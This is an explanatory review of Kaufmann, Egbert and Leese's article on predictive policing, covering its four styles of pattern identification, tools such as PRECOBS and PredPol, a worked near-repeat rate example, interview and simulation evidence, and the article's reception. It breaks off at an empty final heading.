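# "Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns" by Mareile Kaufmann, Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese: argument, evidence and reception

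## What is predictive policing, and what does the article claim about it?

In predictive policing, police use data analysis to estimate where crime is likely soon, or who is likely to commit it or fall victim to it, and act on the estimate. Adensamer and Klausner (2019), in *Ich weiß, was du nächsten Sommer getan haben wirst*, a survey of the practice in Austria, point out that such forecasts are only statements of probability, and they reserve the term "predictive policing" for computer-generated forecasts. Egbert and Leese (2021), in *Criminal Futures*, add to the definition that the software finds patterns in datasets and bases its risk estimates on them. A pattern here is a regularity in crime data that software or an analyst uses as a guide to future crime.

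In *Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns*, a much-cited criminology article, Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese (2018) argue that police software does not simply find such patterns in the data. There are several ways of deciding what counts as a pattern, each based on its own idea of what crime is, and the officers who work with the finished pattern cannot see that idea in it.

The term "predictive policing" is American and fairly recent. In *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025) tentatively trace it to William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, who by 2008 was speaking widely about the department's use of data to anticipate gang violence. The US National Institute of Justice hosted two symposiums on the idea, and consultants and software firms quickly entered the field. The term has since lost much of its appeal. It has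 also never been precise. Police in Denmark and Sweden run large data platforms that may or may not count as predictive policing, depending on who defines it.

Its two main forms differ in what the forecast is about. Person-based prediction produces risk scores for individuals. Some systems compare a person's characteristics with those of known offenders. Others look at the person's contacts, on the theory that people whose friends and relatives shoot someone or get shot are more likely to shoot someone or get shot themselves. Chicago's police applied that theory in the Strategic Subject List, better known as the "heat list", which they began using in 2013. Officers approached people on the list to tell them that the police were already paying attention to them. Egbert and Leese consider this a significant interference with privacy and freedom, even if nothing further happens.

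Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, without identifying individuals. It is the more common form, partly because it fits easily into the way police already plan patrols. Much of it builds on the near-repeat hypothesis, which holds that a burglary raises the risk of further burglaries nearby for a short time. The usual explanation is that professional burglars who have scouted a neighbourhood and succeeded there will use that knowledge again before the police can react. PredPol, a US product later renamed Geolitica, makes its forecasts with mathematics from earthquake research, treating follow-up crimes as aftershocks. PRECOBS, a German product that police forces in Germany and Switzerland have used against burglary, takes a different approach.

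### One forecast in a Swiss police station

Egbert and Leese describe a quiet Monday morning in the summer of 2016. In a back office beside the control room, an officer loads data on the city's residential burglaries from the weekend onto a laptop and starts PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System). After a few mouse clicks, the screen shows areas where the software estimates a raised risk of follow-up burglaries within the next 72 hours.

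The officer checks the data behind each alert before passing it on. He discards one because the break-in seems to have resulted from a troubled relationship and so to be a one-off. For each remaining alert, he writes a short memo with a colour-coded risk map and recommended measures. The memos go to central planning and operations, then to the local stations. Patrols then give the marked areas extra attention. They may stop traffic or check people there, in the hope of deterring burglars or, with luck, catching one.

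When a police force adopts PRECOBS, a simulation based on its past burglaries identifies the areas where near repeats have been most common. For each new burglary, the software needs only the time, method of entry, stolen goods, type of housing and address. It compares these details with "trigger" criteria, which point to a professional offender, and "anti-trigger" criteria, which point to an amateur. The criteria are based on the assumption that a professional drills a window quietly and takes jewellery, while someone who smashes the glass and takes a television is probably not committing a series of burglaries. If a burglary in one of the susceptible areas looks professional, the software issues an alert.

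PRECOBS therefore forecasts only that a crime already on record will be repeated nearby and soon afterwards. Egbert and Leese do not consider the model very complex. They think its main contribution is to automate work that analysts used to do by hand, when forecasts were often out of date before anyone could use them. But the model still depends on a particular view of burglary, in which the offenders who matter are rational professionals and the rest are noise. The officer who discarded the relationship case was applying the same view.

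### The authors and the publication

In 2018 Mareile Kaufmann worked at the University of Oslo's Department of Criminology and Sociology of Law, Simon Egbert at the Institute for Criminological Research of Universität Hamburg, and Matthias Leese at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich. Egbert and Leese had met at a workshop in Freiburg in March 2017 and found they were asking almost the same questions and had begun interviewing some of the same police representatives and developers. They later wrote the book *Criminal Futures* together. The article draws on all three researchers' empirical research into prediction software and how police work with it.

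The *British Journal of Criminology* (Oxford University Press) published the article online on 7 December 2018 and in an issue in 2019 (volume 59, number 3, pages 674–692), so citations give either year. Some of the journal's articles require a subscription, but this one is free to read under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, share and adapt the text as long as they credit the authors.

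### The thesis

The abstract contains four claims, and they depend on one another.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that patterns are "the epistemological core of predictive policing". Epistemology is the study of how people come to know things, so they are claiming that police who use this method learn about future crime only through patterns. The Swiss officer's computer held a list of past burglaries, and only the belief that burglaries follow a regular course turned it into a prediction for the next 72 hours. Kaufmann had written elsewhere in 2018, in a passage that Galis and colleagues quote, that all the software models share the premise that crime is "a calculable, patterned phenomenon". Adensamer and Klausner object that this premise hardly holds for rarer offences.

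Police and statisticians looked for regularities in crime long before there were computers; Egbert and Leese cite work from the 1830s. Kaufmann and colleagues claim that digital tools restate and strengthen the authority that patterns already had. One plausible reason is speed, since a forecast that arrives on Monday morning can direct Monday's patrols. Another is that operators find it hard to argue against a machine, as Egbert and Leese report, although the discarded alert shows that some do. A forecast is also hard to prove wrong once police have acted on it. If no burglary follows, Adensamer and Klausner note, either the patrol prevented it or the forecast was wrong, and nobody can tell which.

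Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the patterns given this authority come from "varying rationalities", or different ways of reasoning about crime, rather than a single method. Egbert and Leese compare two products that show the range. PRECOBS starts from a theory about burglars, while HunchLab, an American product, relies mostly on machine learning to find correlations across many kinds of data and has much less need of a theory in advance. Both mark places for police to patrol, so their output might look the same to a patrol officer.

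The article sorts this variety into four styles of pattern identification. Each style combines a way of deciding what counts as a pattern with the idea of crime behind it. The four styles are what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, categories that a researcher deliberately simplifies in order to compare real cases with them. A piece of software can therefore mix two styles without refuting the scheme.

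The article's remaining claim is that a finished pattern hides the reasoning that produced it and its influence on the culture of the police who use it. This differs somewhat from the familiar worries about trade secrets or algorithms too complicated to follow. PRECOBS is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, but a patrol officer who receives a coloured grid and a list of measures can follow them without ever considering the theory of the professional burglar. How much stays hidden must depend on a person's role in the organisation. The operator on that Monday morning clearly knew what the software was supposed to find, since he overruled it on those grounds.

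Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese call patterns political because of this concealment. *Algorithms in Law Enforcement* (2019), a University of Oslo notice for a talk by Kaufmann, illustrates this sense of the word, which has little to do with parties. According to the notice, digital tools influence which phenomena police register, how they analyse them and what they make of them.

In the social study of technology, to *enact* something is to help bring it about through tools and routines while claiming only to describe it. Suppose a police force using PRECOBS sorts its burglaries into professional series and everything else, bases its memos on the series, and sends patrols to check people in the marked streets. In that force's daily work, burglary comes to mean the professional series. Whatever the patrols prevent, notice and write down then goes into the data for the next forecast.

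The data also have a history of this kind. In *Who connects the dots?*, a chapter that draws on interviews with developers, police staff and other experts, Kaufmann (2019) asks who detects the pattern and who makes the data points appear. One interviewee thought that the number of people buying headache medicine could be relevant to a police algorithm. Most countries do not record this number, so police software there cannot find any pattern in it. The same interviewee thought they probably should not record it, for reasons of data protection.

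### How this differs from the complaint about biased data

The more familiar criticism of predictive policing concerns skewed records. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) of its own research, explains that police are more likely to record a crime in a place they patrol heavily than in one they seldom visit, so heavily patrolled places are overrepresented in police data. Software trained on that data learns the imbalance, and its forecasts can send officers back to the same streets.

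*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats this complaint against PredPol, whose mathematics treats some crimes as random first events and others as local aftershocks, which may set off further crimes. The dataset included incidents that police had discovered, and what police discover depends on where their limited number of officers are. A forecast that moves officers therefore changes the data that forecasts are based on.

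Kaufmann and colleagues ask what counts as a pattern, and what idea of crime it rests on, before asking whether it is fair or accurate. If a city's police recorded every burglary with equal care, the objection about skewed records would no longer apply. Someone would still have to decide whether a smashed window and a missing television belong in the forecast, whether the danger lasts three days or three weeks, and whether to buy software for burglary or for fraud.

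Burglary helps separate the two questions. Police learn of most burglaries from victims' reports rather than from patrols, so the distortion that HRDAG describes should be weaker in PRECOBS than in a system that uses, say, drug arrests. But the choice of what to treat as a pattern matters just as much.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Adensamer and Klausner discuss skewed data and pattern recognition separately, and they cite Kaufmann and colleagues for the point that patterns can disguise discriminatory policing from both the public and the police. An officer who would hesitate to say that a district deserves more stops because of who lives there may accept them if the software has coloured the district red.

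## What are the four ways of identifying a pattern, and why are they political?

Whether a smashed window belongs in a burglary forecast depends on how one defines burglary. Kaufmann and colleagues sort the ways of settling such questions into four styles, but their abstract does not name them. The discussion of the styles below relies on that abstract and on *Criminal Futures*, in which Egbert and Leese cite the article for the point that place-based methods differ in their data, theories and models. Egbert and Leese sort these methods into hot spots, near repeats and risk terrain modelling, and add that some risk terrain software works almost entirely from data. These groups are not the article's four styles, but they show that two similar-looking maps can rest on very different ideas of crime.

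### What different methods treat as a pattern

The simplest method is to look for hot spots, small areas that have had more crime than their surroundings, and to expect about the same amount there in future. Analysts need only a list of past crimes and their locations. They assume that crime is fairly stable over time and stays in the same places, so they treat it almost as a property of the place and pay little attention to who commits it. Police respond by patrolling the same streets more heavily. According to *Criminal Futures*, some criminologists do not count this as predictive policing, because it assumes the future will repeat the past and does not require an algorithm.

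In the near-repeat approach, the pattern is a sequence, and the forecast soon expires. The approach focuses on the burglar who returns to a familiar area, whom criminologists picture as an "optimal forager". Criminologists also draw on routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and a lack of protection. Homes often stand empty during working hours, and in autumn and winter it gets dark well before the residents return, so police usually run PRECOBS with different settings for different seasons. The approach suits short, targeted patrols and needs little data beyond what police already collect.

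Risk terrain modelling does not depend on recent crimes, so a street can have a high score with no offences on record. Analysts rate places by any feature they can logically connect to crime, such as metro stations, nightlife, highways or the distribution of income. A large crowd raises the risk of pickpocketing, while heavy traffic may lower the risk of burglary because it slows the getaway. In this model, crime is an opportunity created by the surroundings.

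Society and Space's *Policing and Incarceration* describes a shift in this direction among city police in the United States, whose newer software sends them to places where the surroundings supposedly carry a risk, such as those near a mental health clinic, a bar or a bus stop. Treating each of these as a risk involves a judgement about where danger comes from. If a clinic raises the score of its street, its patients will probably meet more police, although nobody has called them suspects. The method could equally lead a city to improve its lighting or move a bus stop, but the municipality is responsible for lighting, and police departments usually respond to a risk area with patrols.

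HunchLab relies most heavily on data. Azavea, which developed it and sold it to ShotSpotter in 2018, advertised that the algorithm kept adjusting to a police department's own data and so imitated an analyst's years of experience. Egbert and Leese treat such systems as exceptions. In most of the software that police were using when the two wrote, a theory determined which pattern the algorithm searched for. *Epistemologies of predictive policing* (2021) divides the field into three categories rather than four.

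### Three burglaries, several patterns

The following example is invented and does not come from the article. On day 0, burglars drill a window in Mill Street and take jewellery. On day 5, someone smashes a pane in Church Lane, 120 metres away, and takes a television. On day 8, burglars drill a window in Station Road, 350 metres from both houses, and again take jewellery. On day 10, an analyst must decide where to send the patrol.

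A near-repeat rule needs a distance and a period. Haberman and Ratcliffe report that researchers in Queensland found more pairs of burglaries within 200 metres and two months of each other than chance would produce. In Merseyside, other researchers found a similar pattern over the same period but at 400 metres. An analyst using the Queensland distance would link Mill Street and Church Lane and treat Station Road as unrelated, while one using the Merseyside distance would put all three in one cluster. An analyst using the PRECOBS criteria would discard Church Lane, because the broken pane and the television point to an amateur, and would consider alerts around the other two houses. So even people who share the near-repeat hypothesis can disagree about which of the three burglaries belong together.

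PredPol's developers published a model that works differently. Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, traces their inspiration to an algorithm by a French seismologist. The model divides the map into cells and estimates a rate of crime for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the number of burglaries per day that the model predicts for the cell at time t.
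- μ is the cell's background rate, which reflects its long-term level of burglary.
- tᵢ is the day of an earlier burglary in the cell, and Σ means that one adds up the contributions of all of them.
- θ is the average number of follow-up burglaries that one burglary sets off.
- ω is the speed at which this effect fades. At 0.1 per day, the average delay before a follow-up burglary is ten days.
- exp stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

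Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary then adds 0.02 to the daily rate at first and about 0.007 after ten days. Mill Street and Church Lane are in the same cell, which has a low background rate of 0.005. On day 10, the cell's rate is 0.005 + 0.02 exp(−1) + 0.02 exp(−0.5), or about 0.0245. The table also includes the Station Road cell and a cell around Market Square, which has had no recent burglaries but had many in earlier years.

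| Cell | Background rate (μ) | Added by recent burglaries | Rate on day 10 (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street and Church Lane | 0.005 | 0.0195 | 0.0245 |
| Station Road | 0.015 | 0.0164 | 0.0314 |
| Market Square | 0.035 | 0 | 0.0350 |

If there is only one patrol, it goes to Market Square, where none of the three burglaries took place. Doubling θ to 0.4 and changing nothing else raises Station Road to 0.0477 and the Mill Street cell to 0.0440, and Market Square drops to last place.

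In practice, the software estimates these numbers from past crimes, but the developers chose the form of the equation. In it, the effect of a burglary fades at a steady rate and stays inside the cell, and a drilled window counts as much as a smashed one. The equation has no term for the burglar, whether professional or not. *Criminal Futures* places PredPol beside PRECOBS as near-repeat software. That classification fits the sum in the formula, but μ is really a hot spot. PredPol therefore illustrates why the article's styles have to be ideal types.

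A trained model doesn't need a theory of burglars or of aftershocks. One of Kaufmann's interviewees described how the program searches a dataset without being given the locations of the crimes, which the programmers know. It makes a prediction, adjusts its settings when the prediction is wrong and tries again, millions of times, keeping the settings that improve the result. Another developer said that the phases of the moon had unexpectedly come up as a variable, though no research explained why they should matter. The developer suggested that people may see more outside under a full moon, but added that the model's result did not mean that the moon explained the crime.

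Suppose there was a new moon on day 4, so that all three burglaries fell within four days of it. Three cases are too few to establish a link, but suppose also that, over ten years of the city's records, adding the moon and street lighting to the model raises the share of burglaries inside the marked areas from 20 to 21 per cent. The training will then keep both variables. The moon's phase is the same across the whole city, so it can help single out streets only in combination with lighting. At the next new moon, the forecast marks unlit streets, some of them far from Mill Street and Station Road.

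Schabacher (2023), in *AI and the work of patterns*, gives a reason to think that even the moon variable depends on people's ideas about crime. Schabacher distinguishes between a pattern as a template, which people fix in advance like a stencil, and a pattern as a correlation that emerges from data, and argues that AI systems combine the two. They find new correlations using categories that people have already put into the training data. In the example, somebody had to decide which incidents to record as residential burglaries, to score the forecasts by how many of those burglaries they correctly predicted, and to include the moon among the variables.

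A police force could sensibly compare all these forecasts with the next few months' burglaries and keep the most accurate. That would answer part of the question, but it would not settle whether a dark street needs a patrol or better lighting, or whether the force should be forecasting burglary rather than something else.

### From the choice to the patrol and back

The political argument is that people build choices about crime into a tool, the output conceals those choices, officers act on the output, and the results feed back into the police's data and their ideas about crime. The argument is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

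Plenty of evidence shows that choices enter the tool. A developer told Kaufmann that the work begins with the stakeholders, who decide what they want to forecast before anyone looks at data. Some developers then collect as much data as they can get, while others use only the type, place and time of the offence. Criminologists may set the basic parameters, programmers translate them into code, and police officers approve the result. The police records are also selective. One officer estimated that about 20 per cent of the police register 80 per cent of the information in the database. It is unclear how much any single choice matters. In the example, doubling θ moved Market Square from first place to last, but another change might have made no difference, and one would have to test this for each product.

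The concealment has several causes, which call for different remedies. Benbouzid notes that PredPol's source code is a trade secret, so the public can read the equation but cannot check what the company runs. Publishing the code would solve that problem, but it would help less with a complicated trained model because, as one developer told Kaufmann, readers would not understand the algorithm. Some of the concealment is also deliberate and useful, since *Criminal Futures* points out that automation is partly meant to hide complexity from the operator.

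Kaufmann and colleagues mean the pattern itself, which is a result without its reasons. The patrol in the example would receive a marked area whichever method the analyst had used. Kaufmann's interviewees disagreed about whether this matters. One thought that nobody needs to know how an algorithm reached its result as long as the result is good. Another wanted officers to have the reasons so that they could judge their relevance. A third thought that an officer who knew why a flat was at risk could give better advice to the woman who had just been burgled there. The same interviewee thought that people find it harder to question a pattern when they cannot see its parameters.

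This kind of concealment is avoidable. An alert could include a line such as "two burglaries within 120 metres in five days", and an officer could then judge whether the broken pane made a difference. Such a line would be harder to write for a model with hundreds of variables, and sellers may have had little reason to try, because a list of debatable assumptions would not have supported the promise of an objective, data-driven method. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), a chapter of workshop proceedings, the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson recalls that predictive policing arrived with that promise.

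The missing reasons matter most when officers act. One developer told Kaufmann that the team had not wanted police to interpret the output too literally. If a department just sent saturation patrols to every hot spot, the developer said, it would be policing poor minority communities, which was not the software's purpose. The developer was therefore relying on officers' judgement to prevent a misuse that the map encourages. Officers can exercise that judgement only if they know what a high score does and does not mean. They also vary in how far they follow forecasts.

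The hardest part of the argument to demonstrate is that patterns feed back into police culture. One developer cautiously expected that the software might change how officers see the reasons for crime in a particular place, by showing them how a whole community influences individual behaviour. A police officer told Kaufmann that when the police do something to a citizen, "it's based on a higher level of knowledge". This supports the argument more directly, since it shows a forecast giving authority to an intervention, but it is only one person's remark.

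Police culture evidently also shapes the software, at least as much as the software shapes police culture. In the departments that Egbert and Leese studied, analysts usually ran the software between ten and eleven in the morning, because by then the night's burglaries were on file and the results could still reach the next patrol shifts. One department tried an extra evening run and found it of little use. *Criminal Futures* concludes that the organisation of police work and the habits of burglars determined the timing of the analysis.

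The patrols in Market Square could affect the data in either direction. If they deter burglars, residents report fewer burglaries, the background rate falls, and the forecast moves elsewhere. If a later system instead counts the stops that officers record there, Market Square will look worse than before, which is the kind of skew that HRDAG criticizes. Schabacher, quoting the AI researcher Kate Crawford, describes how a classification can have effects that then seem to justify it. A police force that looks only for professional burglary series would be an example.

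### The objection that every method rests on assumptions

A police officer who sticks pins in a wall map also chooses which burglaries to mark. Every analysis leaves something out, and if that is enough to make a method political, then all methods are political and the word doesn't help anyone tell good ones from bad ones. Software may even have an advantage, because a 200-metre limit that appears in a manual is easier to dispute than a detective's hunch.

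The objection succeeds against the bare claim that patterns contain assumptions. Kaufmann and colleagues need more than that claim, and they also argue that the assumptions are concealed and that policing is affected. Even so, they call only for "a stronger reflection about the political nature of patterns", which is compatible with using the software.

In *Criminal Futures*, an officer likens the morning's crime forecast to a weather forecast, which people look at once and do not want updated all day. Weather forecasts also rest on assumptions that most people cannot inspect. But acting on one does not change the weather or lead to anyone being stopped in the street. Police use a crime forecast to decide where to direct their attention, which some residents will welcome as protection and others will experience as suspicion. Whoever sets the distance, the target or the list of risk factors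 therefore helps decide who is protected and who comes under suspicion.

A developer interviewed by Kaufmann described a choice of this kind. The developer said that cleaning up the data and the algorithm would make the predictions less accurate and leave everybody equally worse off, and that it was up to policy makers to decide whether that was a good trade. This is a political question in the ordinary sense, and there is a case for leaving it to people who answer to voters, but they have to know that the question exists. A police force that buys a finished product and checks only how many burglaries it predicts has accepted someone else's answer without considering the question.

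## What evidence supports the argument, and how far does it reach?

Claims about what police buy, understand and overlook need evidence from the people involved. In the abstract, Kaufmann and colleagues describe their evidence as "empirical research about predictive policing software and practices", but they don't say how many people they interviewed or which products they examined. Fuller accounts exist of the studies the three were running at about that time, but the totals for two of those studies cannot be the article's sample, because both continued after it went online on 7 December 2018. Egbert's project in Hamburg ran until the end of that month, and his fieldwork with Leese continued into 2019.

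### The authors' related studies

Kaufmann interviewed 11 people, including developers, programmers, police staff and other experts, and examined seven software models. Watching the software in use would have been ideal, but it would have meant travelling to at least five countries on three continents. Interviews let the study cover a wide range of products, but with fewer than two interviews per product on average. They also suit some questions better than others, since a developer knows first-hand how the team chose its variables but may know much less about what a patrol does with the map.

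Kaufmann set out to learn whether algorithms change how officers react to crime and even what they consider a crime. The project changed direction because she could not separate the algorithm from the databases, paper forms and people around it. The published chapter is mostly about how these produce a forecast together. It covers the original question less, although the article's claim about police culture depends on the answer.

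Egbert and Krasmann (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, the final report of the Hamburg project, asked a very similar question about the German-speaking countries. They drew on 45 interviews, nine participant observations and 353 documents. Their interviewees included developers, officials who had introduced the software, officers who ran the forecasts every day and officers who worked in the areas the forecasts marked. They called their approach "technographic", meaning they focused on how people and devices share a task rather than on the culture of a group.

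The results they put first concern politics and organisation. Police forces adopted the software largely because rising burglary figures had become a political problem. The software continued older developments such as crime mapping and did not revolutionise police work, although it did push the forces to rely more on data and changed what they expect of their staff. The summary of the main results does not include a new understanding of crime, even though the project had set out to look for one.

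The fieldwork by Egbert and Leese covered 11 police departments in Germany and Switzerland between 2016 and 2019. They drew on observations, documents and 62 interviews with police officers of various ranks and people from the industry. The two had begun interviewing some of the same people before they started working together, so some interviews are probably counted in both the 45 and the 62.

### What developers and officers told Kaufmann

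The interviews give the most detail on how data become a forecast. Developers disagreed about whether they had the data they needed. One had never known the team to want a type of data that did not exist somewhere. Another called the data noisy and imperfectly measured, and would have preferred other data that nobody could supply. Both may have been right about their own products, but buyers of either product receive a map without the developer's opinion of the data behind it.

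Some information is lost before any developer is involved. An officer who stops to talk to a woman sitting on her front steps may learn a good deal about the street, but one developer told Kaufmann that the program uses only incidents for which there is a formal report. Even a simple entry on a police form can require a judgement. One interviewee wondered whether police have control of a scene once they have handcuffed someone or once they have given first aid. Another said officers had to write a short account of why they found something suspicious, because nobody could tell this from the data they had entered.

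This last interviewee, a police officer whom Kaufmann identifies only as D, also made the 20 and 80 per cent estimate and spoke of "a higher level of knowledge". The second remark is the best support in the interviews for the claim that patterns carry authority. Since D also made the estimate, the remark suggests that patterns can have this authority even for someone who clearly sees the data's faults. The claim about concealment is also harder to sustain in this case, because the software had not hidden the uneven records from D. However, D was describing a tool that maps networks of people, so the remark may not apply to burglary maps.

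The interviewee who worried about hidden parameters also thought an algorithm that does not explain its results was less transparent than an officer's own judgement. This perhaps overstates how transparent officers are, since they can also find it difficult to say why a street seemed worth a visit, though a colleague can at least ask them.

The interviewees' comments on police culture are mostly expectations. One interviewee predicted that predictive policing would be standard procedure within ten years and would change police culture. Another thought it could change how forces measure their own performance. Interviewee D believed the new knowledge was already having an effect, but found it hard to understand how arrests would in turn alter the algorithm's formula. These are informed guesses by people close to the technology, some of whom were selling a product.

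### Officers who do not follow the forecast

Many officers do not defer to predictive software, although one would expect them to if digital tools reinforce the authority of patterns. A developer told Kaufmann that many officers had been frustrated with a program during testing, and imitated one of them saying "I am smarter than this program is". This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the Swiss operator's decision to discard a PRECOBS alert. Egbert and Krasmann likewise found that acceptance inside German-speaking police forces was largely a matter of rivalry between the officers' experience and the machine's abilities, and that the forces had to work to persuade their own staff.

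The most detailed evidence of resistance comes from Britain. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, report on interviews in 2017 and 2019 with 40 members of four large police organisations that were developing or trying out predictive tools. Senior officers helped recruit the first participants, who then referred others. Participants included frontline officers, detectives, data analysts, software developers and people writing police strategy.

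The title comes from a chief inspector who was helping to develop an app for officers' phones. The app would send officers to a hot spot, much as Uber's app sends a driver to a passenger, and give them a task such as patrolling on foot for 20 minutes. The chief inspector expected resistance and proposed to make the work a game in which officers would score points for visiting hot spots and superiors would recognise the highest scorers.

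Officers who had used such tools were much less enthusiastic. Several complained that the software predicted the obvious, for instance that shop theft would continue in shopping centres. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence found that it named the people and places she already had in mind. Others objected to the data. One pointed out that police disproportionately stop and search young black men, so a forecast based on those searches would point to young black men again. The most sceptical said they would switch the software off, or leave it on and rarely follow its predictions.

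Sandhu and Fussey analysed interviews, not patrol records, so their findings may not reflect how police behave. An officer who calls the software useless may still drive to the marked street on a quiet night. Many of the participants worked in data, intelligence or strategy and probably knew more about the software's faults than the average patrol officer. Sandhu and Fussey do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere. But according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, smaller US agencies such as the one in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, also concluded that the software's predictions added little to what they already knew.

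This evidence counts against any suggestion that officers simply obey the map, but officers can reject the software and still accept the authority of patterns. One inspector told Sandhu and Fussey that an algorithm was unnecessary because anyone could look at past crime trends and make predictions from them. The inspector still fully accepted that crime follows patterns. So did the Swiss operator, who overruled PRECOBS by applying the software's own theory of the professional burglar. The officers who objected to the stop-and-search data went further, since they doubted that the pattern was about crime at all.

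Rank also matters. The chief inspector treated the forecast as objective and wanted to organise patrols around it. Under such a scheme, an officer who thought nothing of the software might still visit the hot spots to earn points, so the pattern would determine where the officer patrolled even though the officer didn't believe in it. The need for a game also shows that its designers expected the forecast to have little influence by itself. *The Digital Leviathan*, a thesis on the Danish police platform POL-INTEL, gives another reason for caution about such plans, as it found that the platform's promised effects and new working methods were rarely fully implemented or successful.

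The British interviews also complicate the claim about what patterns hide from the police. Officers understood the flaws in the data well, and one observed that police data reflect how police categorise crime rather than what crime occurs. The claim may hold best for officers who receive only the finished map, but these studies contain the least direct evidence about them.

### A simulation with artificial crime

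Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, used a simulation to test whether a model can skew policing even when the original data are not skewed. Unlike interviews, a simulation can separate the effect of a model from the effect of the people and records around it, because whoever runs it decides where every crime takes place.

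They fed different patterns of crime into a single model, the published PredPol equation with its background rate and fading aftershocks. Their map had 1,600 cells. In one version, they placed crimes at random to represent positivist theories, which attribute crime to causes beyond the offender's control, such as poverty or mental disposition. In another, they represented the near-repeat hypothesis by placing 2, 10 or 30 per cent of the crimes from the first five days in 32 selected cells, and they placed later crimes at random.

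On each simulated day, the model calculated a rate for every cell. Police went where the rate was high, and their presence increased the share of crimes they recorded there from a base of about 30 per cent. The next day's forecast included the new records.

Even when crime was random throughout, the map split into heavily policed cells and neglected ones. A cell with a chance run of crimes attracted police, the police recorded more of what happened there, and the model treated the extra records as a real difference. Chapman and colleagues could detect this feedback loop by the tenth day. As an invented example, suppose two cells have ten crimes each, and police record three in one cell and six in the other. The next forecast then starts from those counts, although both cells had the same amount of crime.

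The most interesting result for the article is that the records began to look like the aftershock pattern that the model assumes, although no crime in the simulation had set off another. In this small, artificial case, the model helped to produce the regularity it was supposed to describe, which is what Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese mean by enacting.

Chapman and colleagues' own checks support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the choice of a model can create such loops by itself. When they removed police recording from the simulation, the model correctly treated random crime as background. When patrols added only a little to the records, the map did not split either. The loop therefore forms only if patrols follow the forecast and record noticeably more crime where they go. Most burglary records come from victims, so a system like PRECOBS may be closer to the runs in which no loop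 formed.

The simulated crime was also very dense. One run had 16,000 crimes a day across the 1,600 cells, or ten per cell. Chapman and colleagues also tried sparser data modelled on British police records, which they describe as coming from Kent, although the area they name, Hackney, is in London. With these data the model reinforced itself less, but recorded crime bore little relation to actual crime, and they concede that the results on feedback seem inconclusive.

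The experiment also does not compare different ideas of crime in the way the article does. Its "near-repeat" data only start with a few hot spots, and no burglary makes another more likely. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that the random data are an extreme version of positivism, because poverty, for example, is not spread evenly over a city. The experiment uses only one model, but testing whether different styles of pattern identification send police to different places would require running several models on the same crimes. Researchers could do this with the code Chapman and colleagues have published, which can accommodate models based on other theories.

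### Effects on crime and arrests, and the spread of each style

None of the four interview projects measured whether forecasts led to more arrests, changed a neighbourhood or prevented a burglary. Doing so would require comparing areas or periods with and without the software, and such studies had produced little evidence when the article appeared. In *Predictive policing*, a review of benefits and drawbacks, Meijer and Wessels (2019) found that some studies reported a fall in crime and others no effect. They found no empirical evidence for the drawbacks that critics had claimed. That conclusion seems too sweeping, because a simulation of Oakland by Lum and Isaac had already shown in 2016 how skewed police records could skew forecasts. Still, interviews about a tool do not establish its effects on people.

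In a 2018 study, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used a randomised trial with the Los Angeles police to compare arrests, and concluded that predictive policing had not led to biased arrests. Chapman and colleagues object that the trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and that the results might differ with other data or other uses of the forecasts. The objection seems right, but the trial still provides evidence on whether predictive policing leads to biased arrests, which the interviews cannot.

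The R Street Institute cites a 2023 analysis which found that about 23,600 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, by Geolitica, formerly PredPol, almost never matched a reported crime. This does not refute the argument about politics, because an inaccurate forecast can still send a patrol to a street. If anything, it makes it more important to ask why police trusted the forecasts. But the analysis does not show whether a particular idea of crime was responsible for the errors.

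The evidence also cannot show how common each of the four styles is. Kaufmann studied seven models from several countries, and the German and Swiss research concentrated on a region where police had bought or built software mainly to combat burglary. Neither was a survey of the market. The styles are also ideal types, and many products mix them, so a count would first need a rule for classifying the mixtures.

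Such a count would also soon be out of date. *Algorithmic crime prevention*, a later study of a German police analysis unit, describes the unit's software as one of the few predictive policing tools German police still use. The unit's own data scientists maintain the software, which uses a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees) and draws on outside data as well as police records. By contrast, much of the German and Swiss fieldwork for "Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns" dealt with PRECOBS and its theory that burglars return.

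## How have other scholars used and judged the article?

### What the citing works take from it

Scholars cite the article for quite different points, some of which are hard to find in its abstract. In *Infrastructure shortcuts*, a chapter on the private cloud services behind police software, Marciniak lists it among twelve works and describes this research as dealing with "unmasking the 'objectivity' of place-based predictive policing", biased feedback loops and officers' attitudes. Marciniak does not specify which work did what, so a reader who knew only this sentence could take the article for a study of skewed data.

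In *Predictive Policing*, a German sociology congress paper, Egbert and Heimstädt describe the academic literature on the social consequences of predictive policing as almost too large to survey and cite the article as one of ten examples. This is a self-citation, since Egbert co-wrote the article.

In a chapter on Sweden in the volume edited by Galis and colleagues, Giorgos Mattes cites the article for the criticism that predictive policing can lead to "over-policing of certain communities". Mattes cites two other scholars in the same sentence for the point about compromised transparency, which is closer to the article's argument. Adensamer and Klausner's citation, on disguised discrimination, was more exact.

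These citations suggest that people who write about predictive policing consider the article relevant. They are not endorsements, and none of these scholars tests or disputes the four styles. Egbert and Leese's later book, *Criminal Futures*, has had closer attention. Nikolaus Poechhacker reviewed it in 2022 and called it an important contribution to the debate on digital police work. Scholars who want to discuss Egbert and Leese's research at length may turn to the book instead.

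### Is its sense of politics too narrow?

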